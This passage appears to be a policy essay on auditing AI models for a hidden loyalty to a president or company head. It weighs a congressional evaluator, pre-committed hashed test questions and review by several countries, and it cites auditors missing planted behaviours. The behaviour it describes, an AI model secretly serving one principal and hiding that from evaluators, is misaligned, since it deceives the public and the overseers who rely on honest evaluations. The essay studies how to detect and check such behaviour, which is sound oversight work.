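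Both sides could be right, depending on whom the loyalty serves. If Halden's loyalty serves its chief executive, a reviewer with the president's attention helps, because that reviewer is more likely to get a dangerous model delayed. If it serves the president, the same closeness means the first people to hear of it would be those with the most to lose from its exposure. The change removes a layer of distance between the reviewer and the president but no legal safeguard, since the Commerce Department was never independent of the president either.

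### An evaluator that answers to Congress

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or a new body with similar protection. Dillingham and colleagues also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until lawmakers defunded it in 1995. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

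The GAO is fairly well protected because its head serves a single 15-year term and the president can't dismiss them. The old technology office had a different protection that would suit this task, a governing board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties. A board like that could let each party choose half of the test questions, so neither would have to trust the other's idea of neutrality. Democrats might ask the model to criticise a Republican president's use of emergency powers, and Republicans might ask the matching question about a Democratic president.

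The evaluator would also start with an advantage that Halden's other reviewers lacked, because the president is an obvious candidate for the principal. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, simple questioning exposed nothing until the auditors knew the principal's name.

Congress can't give its own agency the power to enforce the law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of the GAO could not exercise executive powers because Congress can remove them. So a congressional evaluator could publish a finding, but someone else would have to stop the release or cancel the contract. Lawmakers could refuse to fund the contract, but a majority from the president's party might not want to.

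A model could also have a hidden loyalty to members of Congress. A committee chair who controlled the evaluator's budget might not welcome a report that a popular model favored committee chairs. This is less worrying than the same problem in the executive branch, because power in Congress is divided among hundreds of people who compete with each other.

FAI thinks developers might welcome such an evaluator, because they could tell an official who wanted a loyalty built into a model that the evaluator would find it. This excuse would be useful, but for now it would be partly a bluff, because auditors have often missed planted behaviours.

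### Publishing the results

Congress will probably move slowly, so FAI suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models now. Some already have, including the Oversight Board, which didn't need any government's permission for its flyer test. Independent tests can't cover models that agencies run on classified networks, or a version that Halden makes only for the White House.

Even if a rule made government reviewers report on every model by a fixed date, they could still leave out an embarrassing question. To prevent that, they could publish a hash of the full list of questions before the test and the questions themselves a few months later. Anyone could then check that no question had been removed, and Halden couldn't train its model on the questions in advance.

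Publishing test results doesn't help if nobody tests for loyalty. CAISI could publish every result from its hacking and biology tests without revealing whether a model favours the president.

### Review by several countries

Testers in one country have no obvious reason to protect a loyalty to another country's leader. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

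The arrangement depends on both governments allowing it. Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (City AM, 25 September) that the American request that briefly kept new models from AISI that month came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with allies. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model".

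Politico had first reported the story a day earlier, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Stan. The White House didn't reply to either outlet. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged that the institute didn't have Anthropic's latest model. He said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

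It isn't clear whether the request caused Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the request, but *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the decision on 9 September, two weeks before the request became public. Anthropic said at the time that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" would also fit an earlier private request.

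Washington's stated reason was security, which may well be true. But a government that wanted to protect a hidden loyalty could make the same request, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. One of the two officials to whom CAISI's senior staff were due to report also leads the office behind the request. According to Butcher, who cites the Telegraph, AISI regained access to the models after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. AISI could still lose that access again through diplomacy.

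If American, British and European reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of finding and reporting a loyalty in Halden's model, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one of them will. That chance falls to 51% (1 − 0.7²) if the loyalty serves the president and the American reviewers stay silent, and to zero if the US government also persuades Halden to keep the model from foreign reviewers.

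Foreign reviewers might also keep quiet about a loyalty they found. A British finding that an American model secretly served the president would cause a diplomatic crisis, and Britain's AISI depends on American companies for nearly everything it tests. Ministers have also told AISI not to focus on bias, so it might never look for this kind of loyalty.

The European AI Office is harder to shut out, because it can legally demand access to a model sold in the EU and fine a company that refuses. An American president could still press Halden to delay its European launch. European officials would then have to wait for the model while American agencies used it.
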